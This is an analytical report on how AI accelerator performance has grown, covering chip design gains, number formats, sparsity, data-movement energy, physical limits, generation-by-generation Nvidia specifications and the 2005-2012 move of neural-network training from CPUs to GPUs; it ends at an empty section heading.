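Fuchs and Wentzlaff (2019), in *The Accelerator Wall*, studied how the gains from specialized chips develop after the initial jump. They separated the effect of better transistors from the effect of better design:

gain from design = total gain / gain from transistors

Between 2012 and 2016, the speed of dedicated Bitcoin-mining chips per unit of area rose 510-fold. More and better transistors account for a factor of 307, and design for the remaining factor of 1.7. Fuchs and Wentzlaff's figures imply that the earliest mining chips were already about a thousand times as fast per unit of area as an ordinary processor. They concluded that a new type of chip brings a large gain once, and that later gains come mostly from transistors.

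They found the same in computer graphics. GPU frame rates rose 13- to 16-fold across several generations, while the contribution from design stayed between 1.0x and 1.6x. Design contributed more in neural networks because the field was young. On reprogrammable chips, it sped up two image-recognition networks by up to 6x within a few years.

Computer Architecture Today attributes the slowing improvement of Bitcoin chips to "computational confinement": miners calculate one fixed function, which can be built well in hardware in only a limited number of ways. Matrix multiplication is just as fixed, which suggests that design gains in AI will shrink too. The computation around it is less fixed, because developers keep changing number formats and model structures, and each change gives designers something new to optimize.

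Fuchs and Wentzlaff projected that chips for image-recognition networks could become only 2.1 to 3.4 times as fast as they were then. They assumed that transistors would stop improving at 5 nanometers. Manufacturers have since gone further, so the projection is too low as a limit on total progress.

### Trading one kind of arithmetic for another

Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra (sold as the B300 and in the GB300) is a clear case of a designer reassigning chip area. It has the same manufacturing process and the same 208 billion transistors as the B200. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia shares Blackwell Ultra's secrets*, Nvidia raised peak dense FP4 performance from 10,000 to 15,000 trillion FLOP/s and gave up INT8 and FP64 performance to do so.

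Peak INT8 throughput fell 15- to 28-fold from the B200 to the B300. The B200 peaks at 4,500 trillion operations per second, while Tom's Hardware lists 300 trillion for the B300 and Epoch AI lists 160 trillion. Del Sozzo and colleagues count fewer than eight FP64 units in each of the B300's streaming multiprocessors, compared with 32 in each of the A100's.

This trade explains the B300's unusual ratio of FP4 to FP8 speed, which Del Sozzo and colleagues put at 3.1. Only models that can use FP4 get the additional gain. FP8 matrix arithmetic gets no faster, and INT8 matrix arithmetic loses nearly all its speed.

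Even for FP4, the size of the gain depends on the measure. The B300's dense FP4 peak is 1.5x higher, but its power rating also rose, from 1,200 to 1,400 watts, so its peak per watt is only 1.29x higher. Wccftech lists the same sparse FP4 peak for both chips, 20,000 trillion FLOP/s, which is only a third higher than the B300's dense peak.

NVIDIA also doubled the speed of the units that calculate softmax, a step in attention that matrix units cannot do. Faster matrix arithmetic had increased this step's share of attention's running time, much like the last stage of the video encoder.

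A designer can make this kind of trade only while there is capacity left to give up. Nvidia has already given up more than 90% of the INT8 capacity, so it has little of that left to reassign.

### Skipping zeros

The sparse figures on Nvidia's specification sheets depend on a pattern called 2:4 sparsity, in which at least two of every four consecutive weights are zero. Nvidia's chips have supported it since 2020. If four weights are 0.9, 0, 0 and −0.4, the chip stores only 0.9 and −0.4 and their positions. It selects the first and fourth inputs and does two multiplications instead of four. Every group takes the same time, which keeps the hardware simple. 2:4 sparsity doubles the A100's FP16 peak from 312 to 624 trillion FLOP/s.

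A model with ordinary dense weights runs no faster. To get the doubling, developers first have to prune the model by setting half its weights to zero in the right pattern, without losing too much accuracy.

Sparser models could in principle give a much larger gain. If only 10% of the weights were nonzero, a chip could skip 90% of the multiplications. In *Deep Learning Hardware*, Dally (2022) named such densities as a future direction, but he called it "surprisingly difficult" to actually save energy through sparsity. When zeros appear in irregular places, the chip needs extra circuits to find the nonzero values and match them with their inputs, and these circuits can use more energy than the skipped arithmetic would have. Dally judged that two research designs for irregular sparsity, EIE and SCNN, gave only marginal gains for the whole system.

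### Larger chips

Manufacturing also limits the chip's area. Lithography machines print circuits onto silicon through a mask called a reticle, and they can expose only a limited area at once. *Defying Moore* puts this reticle limit at 830 square millimeters. The H100's die measures 814 square millimeters, so Nvidia could hardly make it any larger.

With Blackwell, Nvidia joined two dies of roughly the maximum size in one package. The link between them carries 10 trillion bytes per second, fast enough for software to treat them as a single chip. Nvidia had put two dies on one board in the 2010s, but the connection between them was much slower.

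Most of Blackwell's improvement in 16-bit arithmetic comes from its second die. Epoch AI lists the GB200 at 2,500 trillion FLOP/s per GPU, which is about 2.5 times the H100's peak but only 1.26 times as much per die.

Joining dies lets more arithmetic units share fast connections, which helps with large models, but it does not reduce the silicon or energy that each operation needs. Smaller dies can lower costs because a smaller share of them have defects, but Blackwell's dies are full-size. A package with ten times the B200's silicon would contain 20 such dies and, at the same power per die, would draw 12 kilowatts.

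### The energy of moving data

Now that arithmetic takes little energy, much of a chip's power goes to moving numbers. In Dally's 2022 figures, reading a 32-bit number takes 5 pJ from a small memory next to the arithmetic unit, 50 pJ from a larger memory elsewhere on the die, and 640 pJ from separate memory chips. For comparison, an FP16 multiply-add takes 1.5 pJ.

Estimates for newer hardware show a similar imbalance. Ho and colleagues estimate that reading from external memory takes about 5 pJ per bit and an FP16 operation takes about 0.15 pJ. At those rates, reading a 16-bit weight takes 80 pJ, and the multiply-add that uses it takes 0.3 pJ.

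When a chip generates text for one user, it does one multiply-add per weight, and arithmetic uses less than half a percent of the combined energy for reading weights and arithmetic. Eliminating the arithmetic energy would save almost nothing. If 100 users share each read, the reading energy falls to 0.8 pJ per multiply-add, and eliminating the arithmetic energy would reduce the combined energy by a factor of 1.4.

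Even at peak throughput, an H100 uses about 0.7 pJ per FP16 operation, roughly 4.7 times the estimate for the arithmetic alone. If those rough figures are right, eliminating every other use of energy would improve energy efficiency by that factor at the same precision.

Engineers can realistically eliminate only part of the energy that a chip spends on everything except arithmetic. Dally cites a wiring technique that cuts the energy of on-chip communication by a factor of four. If that saving applied to everything except arithmetic, the H100's energy per operation would fall by a factor of about 2.4. Dally also reports a 43% efficiency gain in one research design from better choices about where to keep each number. Some companies keep all of a model's weights on the die, which avoids reads from external memory but requires many more chips for a large model.

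An experimental Nvidia chip shows that greater savings are possible. Converge Digest's *NVIDIA previews AI accelerator* (2023) reports that the 5-nanometer prototype reached 95.6 trillion operations per second per watt on BERT, a small language model from 2018. Dally gave the H100's figure as 9 in 8-bit formats, which would make the prototype about ten times as efficient. The H100's dense 8-bit peak and 700-watt rating give 2.8, which would make the prototype 34 times as efficient. Both comparisons use a measured result from a narrow test chip and rated figures for a product that has to train and run models of every size.

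### The physical floor

Physics sets a minimum for the energy of ordinary computation. According to Landauer's principle, erasing one bit releases at least

E = kT ln 2

as heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. At room temperature this is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. The energy that an H100 uses for one FP16 operation would be enough to erase about 240 million bits at this minimum.

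Real chips cannot get close to the Landauer limit. A transistor needs perhaps 10 to 100 times the minimum energy to hold a bit reliably, and each operation switches many transistors and charges the wires between them. Ho and colleagues estimated a more practical floor from these two costs:

energy per operation = (energy per switch × number of switches) + (capacitance per meter × wire length × number of wires × voltage²)

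They chose a plausible range for each quantity and ran a simulation across those ranges. The central estimate for the best possible chip was 4.7 × 10¹⁵ FP4 operations per joule. They assumed that energy per operation rises with the square of the number of bits, which gives 2.9 × 10¹⁴ FP16 operations per joule, about 207 times the H100's efficiency. One standard deviation is a factor of five in either direction, so the possible improvement over the H100 could easily be 40x or 1,000x.

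The B300 is even further from the 4-bit floor, because real chips save much less from shorter numbers than the square rule implies. Its FP4 peak per watt is 1/440 of the central estimate.

The estimate covers conventional digital chips. It leaves out analog computing, optical connections, chips that calculate inside their memory, and reversible logic, which recovers switching energy instead of losing it as heat. These designs could in principle go below the floor, but Ho and colleagues describe reversible logic as very hard to build into digital chips.

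Much of the 207-fold improvement depends on manufacturing advances that chip designers cannot make alone. The lower end of the wire-energy range requires a supply voltage of 0.1 volts, compared with about 0.7 today, and transistors spaced about 2.5 nanometers apart instead of 48. A 2022 industry roadmap projects 0.6 volts and a spacing of 38 nanometers by 2037, with no change in capacitance per meter. Together, those changes would cut each wire's energy by a factor of only 1.7. Epoch AI found that energy efficiency doubles every two years. At that rate, a 207-fold improvement would take about 15 years.

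A single generation can gain much less. Suppose a new chip removed all the instruction overhead (1.27x), repeated the B300's reallocation (1.5x) and gained the 1.45x that *Defying Moore* estimates for running language models on 3-nanometer rather than 7-nanometer transistors. The product is 2.8x, or 5.5x for a model that could make full use of 2:4 sparsity. Both estimates are generous because they combine energy savings with speed gains and assume that none of them overlap.

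## Specification records: how large each generation's step has been

Between 2012 and 2024, the highest peak performance on Nvidia's specification sheets rose about 5,000-fold, but no single generation raised it more than 5.9-fold. *DL Efficiency Through Technology* (Dally, 2024) charts this growth through eight chips, from the K20X to the B200. It uses each chip's best available figure for running AI models, so the number format varies, and the figures from the A100 onward assume sparsity. The chart's axis is labelled INT8, but five of the eight figures are for FP32, FP16 or FP4.

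The table shows his series beside one that uses only dense FP16 figures from Epoch AI's list of chips. The last row adds Rubin, Nvidia's 2026 GPU, using Nvidia's current specifications. Peaks are in trillions of operations per second.

| Chip | Format of Dally's figure | Peak | Step | Dense FP16 peak | Step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| K20X (2012) | FP32 | 3.94 | – | – | – |
| M40 (2015) | FP32 | 6.84 | 1.7x | – | – |
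| P100 (2016) | FP16 | 21.2 | 3.1x | 21 | – |
| V100 (2017) | FP16, matrix units | 125 | 5.9x | 125 | 5.9x |
| Quadro 8000 (2018) | INT8 | 261 | 2.1x | – | – |
| A100 (2020) | INT8, sparse | 1,248 | 4.8x | 312 | 2.5x |
| H100 (2022) | FP8, sparse | 4,000 | 3.2x | 989 | 3.2x |
| B200 (2024) | FP4, sparse | 20,000 | 5.0x | about 2,250 | 2.3x |
| Rubin (2026) | FP4, sparse | 50,000 | 2.5x | 4,000 | 1.8x |

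### Taking the steps apart

Most of the large steps in Dally's series shrink when number format and sparsity are held constant. The B200's 5.0x combines a doubling from FP4 with a 2.5x gain at the same precision, most of which comes from its second die. The A100's 4.8x includes a doubling from sparsity, which leaves 2.4x. The P100's 3.1x includes a doubling from FP16, which leaves about 1.6x. Nearly all of the Quadro's 2.1x comes from moving to INT8.

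The V100 is the exception. Its 5.9x gain compares FP16 with FP16 and involves no sparsity. Its ordinary arithmetic units were about 1.5 times as fast as the P100's, and its new matrix units were four times as fast as its ordinary units. At the 2.3-year doubling time that Epoch AI found for a fixed number format, a 5.9x gain would take 5.9 years, but the V100 arrived 14 months after the P100.

From the K20X to the B200, three changes of number format accounted for 8x of the total gain and sparsity for another 2x. Dividing the total gain by 16 leaves a like-for-like gain of about 320x in a little over eleven years, or a doubling every 1.4 years.

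The choice of chips affects the apparent size of a step as much as the choice of format does. A chart of data-center chips could reasonably leave out the Quadro 8000, which was a workstation card. The chart would then show a 10x step from the V100 to the A100, large enough to look like a one-step jump. Dense FP16 throughput rose only 2.5x, from 125 to 312 teraflops, and the switch to INT8 and the use of sparsity each account for another factor of two.

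The same pair of chips shows another apparent tenfold step, from the V100's peak of 16 trillion FLOP/s in FP32 to the 160 trillion that the A100's matrix units reached in the shortened TF32 format. A developer whose software used FP32 could see a very large gain from the new chip. But the V100 already reached 125 trillion FLOP/s in FP16, so for a developer who had switched to that format, TF32 on the A100 offered only about 1.25 times as much. The A100's ordinary FP32 units were only about a quarter faster than the V100's.

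The gain across two generations comes closer to a single large jump. The V100's FP16 peak was 18 times the M40's FP32 peak, and the V100 was released only 19 months later. The gain is the product of 2x from the shorter format, 4x from matrix units and 2.3x from everything else. It exceeds tenfold, but it took two launches and a change of format.

### Rubin and other makers' chips

Rubin's gain depends heavily on the format. Its dense peak is 1.6 times that of the GB200, the faster version of Blackwell, in FP16 and 3.5 times in both FP8 and FP4. In INT8, however, Wccftech's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin Achieves 40 Million Times More Compute in 10 Years* lists Rubin at 250 trillion operations per second, a twentieth of what Epoch AI lists for the GB200. Nvidia has evidently continued the reallocation it began with the B300. The FP16 column understates Rubin's gain for models that run in FP8 or FP4, but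 even 3.5 times is far from tenfold.

Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia launches Vera Rubin NVL72 AI supercomputer at CES* reports that the system Nvidia announced in January 2026 has an inference peak of 50,000 trillion FLOP/s, "5x that of Blackwell GB200". That multiple compares a sparse figure with a dense one, since Nvidia's specifications mark Rubin's 50,000 as sparse and the GB200's dense FP4 peak is 10,000. The increase is 2.5x if both figures are sparse and 3.5x if both are dense. The two ratios differ because sparsity doubles Blackwell's peak but raises Rubin's only from 35,000 to 50,000.

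The GB200 was also no longer the best chip on sale. The B300 already had a dense FP4 peak of 15,000 teraflops, and Rubin's peak is 2.3 times that.

Other makers' gains between generations look similar. In Epoch AI's list, 16-bit matrix performance rose about 3.5x from Amazon's first Trainium chip to its second, 3.8x from Intel's Gaudi2 to Gaudi3, and 3.4x from AMD's MI250X to its MI300X. Google's TPU v6e was 4.6 times as fast as the v5e, but the v5e was slower than the earlier v4. The v6e was only twice as fast as the v5p, the fastest earlier TPU.

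The largest step among these chips is in INT8, where the MI300X's peak speed is 6.8 times the MI250X's. The MI250X ran INT8 no faster than FP16, so a factor of two came from AMD adding the usual doubling of speed for 8-bit numbers. The remaining factor of 3.4 matches the 16-bit step.

### Huang's law and its ingredients

Nvidia calls this growth Huang's law, after its chief executive, Jensen Huang. According to Merritt's *Heeding Huang's Law*, *IEEE Spectrum* coined the term and a *Wall Street Journal* column made it popular. Huang's law has no single mechanism behind it, unlike Moore's law, which described a steady rise in the number of transistors on a chip. Dally explains the growth as separate gains multiplied together. He gave this explanation for the decade to the H100 and later extended it to the B200.

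| Source of the gain | K20X to H100 | K20X to B200 |
|---|---|---|
| Number formats | 16x | 32x |
| Complex instructions | 12.5x | 12.5x |
| Manufacturing | 2.5x | 3x |
| Sparsity | 2x | 2x |
| Die size | – | 2x |
| Product | 1,000x | 4,800x |

Multiplying the factors for the B200 gives a figure close to the 5,076x in the chart. "Complex instructions" are the dot-product and matrix instructions, and "die size" refers to the B200's second die. Manufacturing contributed little. Nvidia's move from 28-nanometer to 5-nanometer transistors in the decade to the H100 brought a 2.5x gain, which is less than 10% a year.

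Dally's 16x for number formats is hard to reconcile with the specification sheets. Going from FP32 to 8 bits halves the width twice, and each halving normally doubles peak throughput, which gives 4x. But a multiplier's size falls roughly with the square of its bit width, so an 8-bit multiplier is about a sixteenth the size of a 32-bit one. Dally may be crediting formats with the extra arithmetic units that fit on the chip once multipliers became smaller. If formats are credited only with the two doublings, they gave 4x, sparsity gave 2x, and everything else gave about 125x. His decomposition is a reasonable account of where the gains came from, but dividing a vendor's multiple by 16 would overcorrect for number formats.

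Several of these gains are hard to repeat. Only two halvings remain below 4 bits, the large saving from matrix instructions has already happened, and a second die doubles the silicon as well as the performance. Some of the growth came from using more power. Dally puts the improvement in energy efficiency at 1,250x over the same twelve years, which implies that a B200 draws about four times as much power as a K20X. He expects another tenfold improvement in hardware efficiency from better sparsity, number formats and data movement combined, but gives no date.

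Del Sozzo and colleagues object to Huang's law as a measure of progress because it mixes number formats. Huang's 2024 version starts with the P100 at 19 trillion FLOP/s in FP16 and ends with the B200 at 20,000 trillion in sparse FP4. That is a thousandfold gain in eight years, or 138% a year. The fastest growth Del Sozzo and colleagues found at a constant precision was 73% a year, for FP16 with sparsity, so mixing formats appears to nearly double the rate.

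Format explains only part of that difference. Halving the number format twice and adding sparsity account for 8x of the thousandfold gain, and the remaining 130x or so still amounts to 84% a year. The choice of starting point explains much of the rest. The P100 was the last flagship before matrix units, so a trend that starts there includes the large one-time gain from adding them, even if every figure uses the same format. From the V100 to the B200, dense FP16 performance rose 18-fold, or about 53% a year.

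### Two independent estimates of the trend

Two studies fitted exponential trends to the specifications of many chips and got different growth rates for 16-bit performance. Epoch AI found that it grew 36% a year, doubling every 2.3 years, while Del Sozzo and colleagues found that it grew 62% a year, doubling every 1.43 years.

Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023) covered 47 chips that researchers had used in notable AI experiments, along with 1,948 other GPUs. FP32 performance doubled every 2.3 years in both groups. The uncertainty range for the AI chips was 2.1 to 2.6 years, too narrow to explain the disagreement. Epoch AI has since added more AI chips to the collection and found that 16-bit performance improved at nearly the same rate.

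Epoch AI fits a separate trend for each format and treats matrix units as a separate category. To measure the gain from switching, it compares the average heights of the trend lines over the years they share, usually from about 2016. It estimates that, compared with ordinary units in FP32, matrix units are about 6 times as fast in TF32, 11 times in FP16 and 13 times in INT8. These gains account for about half of the overall improvement since the formats appeared. Switching from FP32 to matrix FP16 adds nearly as large a multiple as eight years of growth at 36% a year, which gives about 12x.

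The comparison works only if the trend lines are roughly parallel, which Epoch AI says they have been so far. Nvidia's retreat from INT8 will make that harder to maintain. Chips also vary widely around the averages. Epoch AI says the H100 is 59 times as fast in INT8 as in FP32, but the dense figures in its list give a ratio of 30. The higher number seems to come from the sparse INT8 figure.

Del Sozzo and colleagues studied 102 Nvidia data-center GPUs released from 2007 to 2025. They fitted a straight line to the logarithm of each specification over time:

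performance = α × e^(βt)

Here t is the year, α sets the starting level and β the growth rate, so the doubling time is ln 2 / β. For each chip they used the fastest circuit available at a given precision, switching from ordinary units to matrix units as soon as Nvidia introduced them. For GPUs before 2016, which had no FP16 circuits, they used the FP32 figure.

| Quantity | Growth per year | Doubling time |
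|---|---|---|
| FP16, dense | 62% | 1.43 years |
| FP16, with sparsity | 73% | 1.27 years |
| FP16, dense, fastest GPU of each year | 69% | 1.32 years |
| FP32, dense | 51% | 1.67 years |
| Memory size | 23% | 3.29 years |
| Memory bandwidth | 23% | 3.41 years |

Del Sozzo and colleagues probably differ from Epoch AI mostly because they treat matrix units differently. They include the one-time gain from FP32 to matrix FP16 in their FP16 line, while Epoch AI measures it separately, at 11x. Spread over the 18 years of Epoch AI's data, that gain is about 14% a year. Compounded with Epoch AI's 36% annual growth, it gives about 55%.

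The rest may come from the choice of chips. Epoch AI's trend covers about 170 devices from many makers, and each counts equally even if few developers used it. Del Sozzo and colleagues argue that Nvidia's data-center GPUs better represent what most AI companies run. They also argue for combining the two kinds of circuit because more of one leaves less space on the die for the other, and cite the B300 as an example.

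Epoch AI's list does not separate ordinary and matrix performance as cleanly as its method suggests. It gives the H100 about 130 trillion FLOP/s for ordinary FP16 and 990 trillion for matrix FP16, but it enters the B200's matrix figure in both columns. The ordinary series therefore shows a false 17-fold rise from the H100 to the B200, and entries like this push up the 36% estimate.

The faster rate describes how quickly Nvidia's customers gained 16-bit performance over the whole period, including the arrival of matrix units. The slower rate is closer to the growth between such events. Neither rate fits recent flagships especially well. From the V100 to Rubin, dense FP16 performance rose 32-fold in about nine years, doubling every 1.8 years.

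### The lag of memory bandwidth

Memory bandwidth has also grown more slowly than arithmetic performance in the Nvidia data, though it doubled every 3.41 years, compared with the 4.1 years Epoch AI found. For the fastest Nvidia GPU of each year, bandwidth doubled every 2.7 years, about half as often as FP16 performance. Across all 102 GPUs, FP16 operations per byte of bandwidth grew by 32.5% a year.

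Memory bandwidth rose by a factor of only 2.2 even when Nvidia changed memory technology. In 2016, the company began to use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which has a much wider connection to the die than the graphics memory in earlier GPUs. According to Del Sozzo and colleagues, the P100 could read 732 billion bytes per second, while the best of the previous generation reached 333 billion.

Most of memory bandwidth's lag behind compute developed between the P100 and the H100. Dense FP16 performance rose 47-fold over those six years, while memory bandwidth rose about 4.5-fold. A program needed 29 operations per byte moved to or from memory to reach the P100's peak, but about 300 to reach the H100's.

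Since then, bandwidth has grown 5.8x, faster than the 4.0x growth in dense FP16 performance. It rose from 3.3 trillion bytes per second on the H100 to 8 trillion on the B200 and 19.2 trillion on Rubin, or 2.4x at each step. But peak FP8 performance rose 8.8x from the H100 to Rubin, which raised the operations needed per byte from 600 to about 910. Whether the gap is closing therefore depends on which format developers use, and they are moving to shorter ones.

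For memory-bound work, memory bandwidth is therefore a better guide than peak compute to what a new generation adds. A developer who moved from a B200 to Rubin and kept the same number format could generate text for one user up to 2.4 times as fast, even though peak FP8 throughput rose more than 3.5-fold.

### What peak figures leave out

Del Sozzo and colleagues point out that Nvidia calculates peak figures at the boost clock, a high speed that the chip can hold only briefly before it gets too hot or exceeds its power rating. The power rating is itself a rough guide, typically about two-thirds of the maximum draw. If two generations fall short of their boost clocks by different amounts, the ratio of their peak figures will misstate even the gain in arithmetic speed.

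The figures can also change before customers receive the chip. Nvidia gave Rubin's memory bandwidth as 22 trillion bytes per second at launch, but the current specification is 13% lower. Nvidia also publishes less detail about its newest chips than it did about earlier ones, so Del Sozzo and colleagues had to infer the B200's and B300's specifications from those of multi-GPU boards.

A single chip's peak performance also doesn't measure how fast chips exchange data, which matters for any model too large for one chip. Two chips with the same peak can therefore perform very differently in a large cluster. Epoch AI found that the standard connection in AI hardware, PCI Express, went from 32 billion bytes per second in 2011 to 128 billion in 2023. Nvidia's own NVLink provided 900 billion on the H100.

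Software can raise a chip's real performance without changing its specification. NVIDIA reports that software improvements alone made the A100 up to 2.5 times as fast on standard training tests within two and a half years, as large a gain as the like-for-like step from the V100 to the A100.

Peak performance figures also leave out price. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that the release price of each year's fastest GPU rose by about 23% a year, and its power rating by about 9%. Across all the GPUs with known prices, dense FP16 performance per dollar grew by 41% a year, doubling about every two years. These prices are uncertain because large customers negotiate their own and the study left out about a third of the GPUs for lack of data.

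## Case history: from CPUs to GPUs, 2005–2012

No generation of Nvidia's chips raised peak performance tenfold, but users can also gain speed by switching to a different kind of chip. Between 2005 and 2012, researchers moved neural-network training from central processing units (CPUs), the general-purpose chips that run most software, to GPUs. Many reported that training ran 10 to 70 times as fast, which makes the switch the strongest historical candidate for a one-step jump in AI compute. Intel disputed the size of the gain in 2010, when it measured an average GPU advantage of 2.5x in its own tests.

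### Why graphics chips suited the work

Engineers design a CPU core to finish a single task quickly. *Debunking the 100X GPU vs. CPU Myth* (Lee, Kim et al., 2010) explains that this takes complex circuits that predict the next instructions and reorder them, so only a few cores fit on a die. A GPU has to calculate the colors of many pixels, and it can calculate each one separately. Its designers therefore gave up speed on single tasks and filled the die with simple arithmetic units. When one group of pixels is waiting for data from memory, the chip works on another.

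Training a neural network is similar, because it consists mostly of multiplying large matrices, and the chip can calculate each entry of the result separately.

The three most useful comparisons from this period all used Nvidia's GTX 280 graphics card. Two came from academic researchers and the third from Intel, which compared the card with its own Core i7-960.

| | Core i7-960 | GTX 280 | Ratio |
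|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors | 0.7 billion | 1.4 billion | 2x |
| Peak in FP32, billion FLOP/s | 102 | 311 to 933 | 3.0x to 9.1x |
| Memory bandwidth, billion bytes per second | 32 | 141 | 4.4x |

The GPU's lower peak figure counts one operation per arithmetic unit per cycle. The higher figure counts three: a multiplication and an addition in one combined instruction, plus another multiplication in a separate circuit. Matrix multiplication can use the combined instruction but gains little from the extra multiplication, so the GPU's practical peak for this work is about six times the CPU's. By these specifications, the GPU should have been four to six times as fast at training a neural network, depending on whether memory or arithmetic was the bottleneck.

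### What CUDA changed

Until 2007, a programmer who wanted to use a GPU for anything other than graphics had to express the calculation as a series of graphics operations. *Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition* (Cireşan, Meier and colleagues, 2010) describes such programs as hard to write and debug. Still, Steinkraus and colleagues ran a small neural network on a GPU in 2005, and another group soon did the same with a convolutional network, a type that suits images. Both groups achieved fairly modest speedups.

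Nvidia removed this obstacle with CUDA, which let programmers write code for its GPUs in a version of the common language C. In a November 2006 press release, Nvidia promised that CUDA would solve complex problems "up to 100 times faster than traditional approaches". It announced a public test version in February 2007.

The first chips to support CUDA were an ordinary hardware improvement. The Associated Press's *Nvidia Unveils Latest Graphics Chips* (2006) reported that the new GeForce 8800 cards had twice the power of earlier models, cost $599 and $449, and were mainly for serious gamers. The faster card had 128 arithmetic units and 86 GB/s of memory bandwidth, according to Tech ARP's *The World's First DX10 GPUs*.

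Gamers also paid for most of the development. *Deep Learning in Neural Networks* (2014), a survey of the field, reports that several groups built special chips for neural networks in the 1990s. It attributes the later breakthrough to GPUs, which the large and competitive video game market had made cheap.

### The experiments

Raina, Madhavan and Ng (2009), in *Large-scale Deep Unsupervised Learning using Graphics Processors*, trained deep belief networks, which learn patterns from unlabelled data one layer at a time. They compared a GTX 280 GPU with a 3.16 GHz dual-core CPU. Their CPU program used Goto BLAS, a highly tuned library for matrix arithmetic, and their GPU times included moving data on and off the card. The table shows how long each chip took to process a million examples for one layer.

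| Weights in the layer | Dual-core CPU | GPU | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 million | 497 s | 38.6 s | 12.9x |
| 4.2 million | 2,987 s | 184 s | 16.2x |
| 36.9 million | 93,586 s | 1,376 s | 68.0x |
| 45.1 million | 125,381 s | 1,726 s | 72.6x |

For a four-layer network with 100 million parameters, the GPU cut training from several weeks to about a day. The earlier networks that Raina and colleagues listed had fewer than 4 million parameters.

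Raina and colleagues attribute the larger speedups to the GPU being more efficient on large matrices. But in their measurements, most of the increase came from the CPU taking longer per weight. Between the second and third rows, the number of weights rose 8.8-fold and the GPU's time 7.5-fold, while the CPU's time rose 31-fold. If the CPU's time had grown in proportion to the number of weights, the last two speedups would have been about 19x.

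Other models gained less. A network that connected each patch of an image to its own group of units required many small matrix operations, and it ran about 10 times as fast on the GPU as on the CPU. Sparse coding, which represents each image as a combination of a few basic patterns, ran 5 to 15 times as fast.

Moving data to the GPU could also cancel its advantage. Multiplying two 1,000-by-1,000 matrices took about 20 milliseconds, and the arithmetic took only 0.5% of that time. Raina and colleagues avoided most of this delay by keeping the weights in the GPU's memory throughout training.

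Cireşan and colleagues used the GTX 280 to train plain, fully connected networks on MNIST, a standard set of 70,000 handwritten digits. The card ran the training calculations 40 times as fast as a quad-core Intel CPU. It also cut the time needed to distort the images, which created more training examples, from 93 seconds to 9. Their best network misread 0.35% of the test digits, a record at the time. It trained for 114.5 hours, and would have taken more than six months at a fortieth of the speed.

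The same group turned to convolutional networks the next year. In *High-Performance Neural Networks for Visual Object Classification*, Cireşan, Meier and colleagues (2011) found that newer Nvidia cards ran these networks 10 to 60 times as fast as a CPU program tuned by the compiler. One pass through the training data took 35 minutes on the GPU and more than 35 hours on the CPU. Replacing a GTX 285 with a GTX 480, which had a new cache that made careful manual tuning less necessary, also made their GPU program two to three times as fast.

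A 2012 result made GPUs standard. In *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton (2012) trained a network with 60 million parameters, later known as AlexNet, on 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 categories. In that year's ImageNet contest, the correct category was missing from AlexNet's five best guesses for 15.3% of images, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up.

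AlexNet trained for five to six days on two GTX 580 cards. Each card had only 3 GB of memory, too little for the whole network, so Krizhevsky and colleagues split the network in half across the cards and let the halves exchange data only at certain layers. Their advantage also came partly from the simple function they chose for the network's artificial neurons. In a smaller test, a network using this function reached a given training error in a sixth of the steps needed with the usual one.

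Krizhevsky and colleagues did not compare their GPUs with a CPU. If each of their cards was 10 to 60 times as fast as a CPU, the range found in the 2011 experiments, a single CPU would have needed between about 100 days and two years for the same work.

The other way to get that much compute was to use many CPUs. In the same year, a Google project described in the blog post *Large Scale Deep Learning at Google* trained a large image network on 16,000 CPU cores. A company with large data centers could do that, while a university group could buy two graphics cards.

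### Intel's test of the same card

Lee and colleagues, all at Intel, tested published claims that GPUs were 10 to 1,000 times as fast as CPUs. They chose 14 small programs that perform the main computations in applications such as image processing, physics simulation and databases, and tuned most of them for both Intel's Core i7 CPU and Nvidia's GTX 280 GPU. For the rest they used the best existing code, including Nvidia's library for matrix multiplication on the GPU. On average, the GPU was 2.5 times as fast as the CPU.

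| Program | GPU speed relative to CPU |
|---|---|
| Collision detection | 14.9x |
| Adding scaled vectors | 5.3x |
| Matrix multiplication | 3.9x |
| Convolution | 2.8x |
| Sorting | 0.8x |
| Constraint solving (game physics) | 0.5x |

The 2.5x matches the geometric mean of the 14 ratios, which limits the influence of extreme results, while the arithmetic mean is 3.6x. Neither is a good guide to speedups on neural networks, because both include programs like sorting that have little to do with them. Matrix multiplication and convolution, which are much closer to the work of training, gained 3.9x and 2.8x. Collision detection had an unusually high ratio because the GPU has a circuit for looking up image textures.

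Lee and colleagues made three main changes to the CPU programs:

- They split the work among all four cores, which made most programs three to four times as fast.
- They divided the data into blocks small enough for the cache, so that the CPU could reuse each block before fetching the next. This made sorting and searching three to five times as fast.
- They rearranged the data so that the CPU could use vector instructions, which apply one operation to four numbers at once.

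These gains multiply, so a program without them can easily run ten times slower than necessary. An earlier study had reported that a fluid simulation ran 114 times faster on a GPU than on a CPU. After Lee and colleagues tuned the CPU version, the GPU's lead fell to 5x, close to the ratio of the two chips' memory bandwidths, because bandwidth now limited both.

The comparison favored the GPU in one respect, because Lee and colleagues left out the time needed to move data to and from the card. They describe their GPU results as an upper bound for real applications.

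### Where the large multiples came from

Intel's measurements help explain the 72.6x speedup that Raina and colleagues reported. Their training method uses each weight about five times per example, with one multiplication and one addition each time. For the largest layer, that makes about 450 trillion operations per million examples, so the GPU ran at about 260 billion FLOP/s and the CPU at about 3.6 billion.

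On matrix multiplication, Lee and colleagues at Intel got 364 billion FLOP/s from the same GPU and 94 billion from the Core i7. Raina and colleagues' GPU program was within a factor of 1.4 of Intel's speed, but their CPU program was slower than Intel's by a factor of 26. The Core i7 had twice as many cores and a newer design, but that can explain only part of the gap.

A similar estimate can be made for Cireşan and colleagues' 40x speedup. Their GPU updated up to 5 billion weights per second. It read each four-byte weight twice to calculate the change and once more to apply it, then wrote the new value. That comes to 16 bytes per weight, or up to 80 billion bytes per second. At a fortieth of that speed, the CPU moved 2 billion bytes per second. The Core i7 could move up to 32 billion, so a perfectly tuned program could have come within a factor of 2.5 of the GPU. Cireşan and colleagues wrote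 that vector instructions could give at most a fourfold speedup and that using several cores was "not easy", which suggests that their CPU program did neither.

The blog post *Debunking the 100× GPU vs. CPU myth* (2010) recounts an attempt to reproduce a striking GPU result. The original researchers had used a basic version of a standard mathematics library on the CPU. The manufacturer's tuned version was ten times as fast, which reduced the GPU's advantage to about 2.5x.

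### Nvidia's reply

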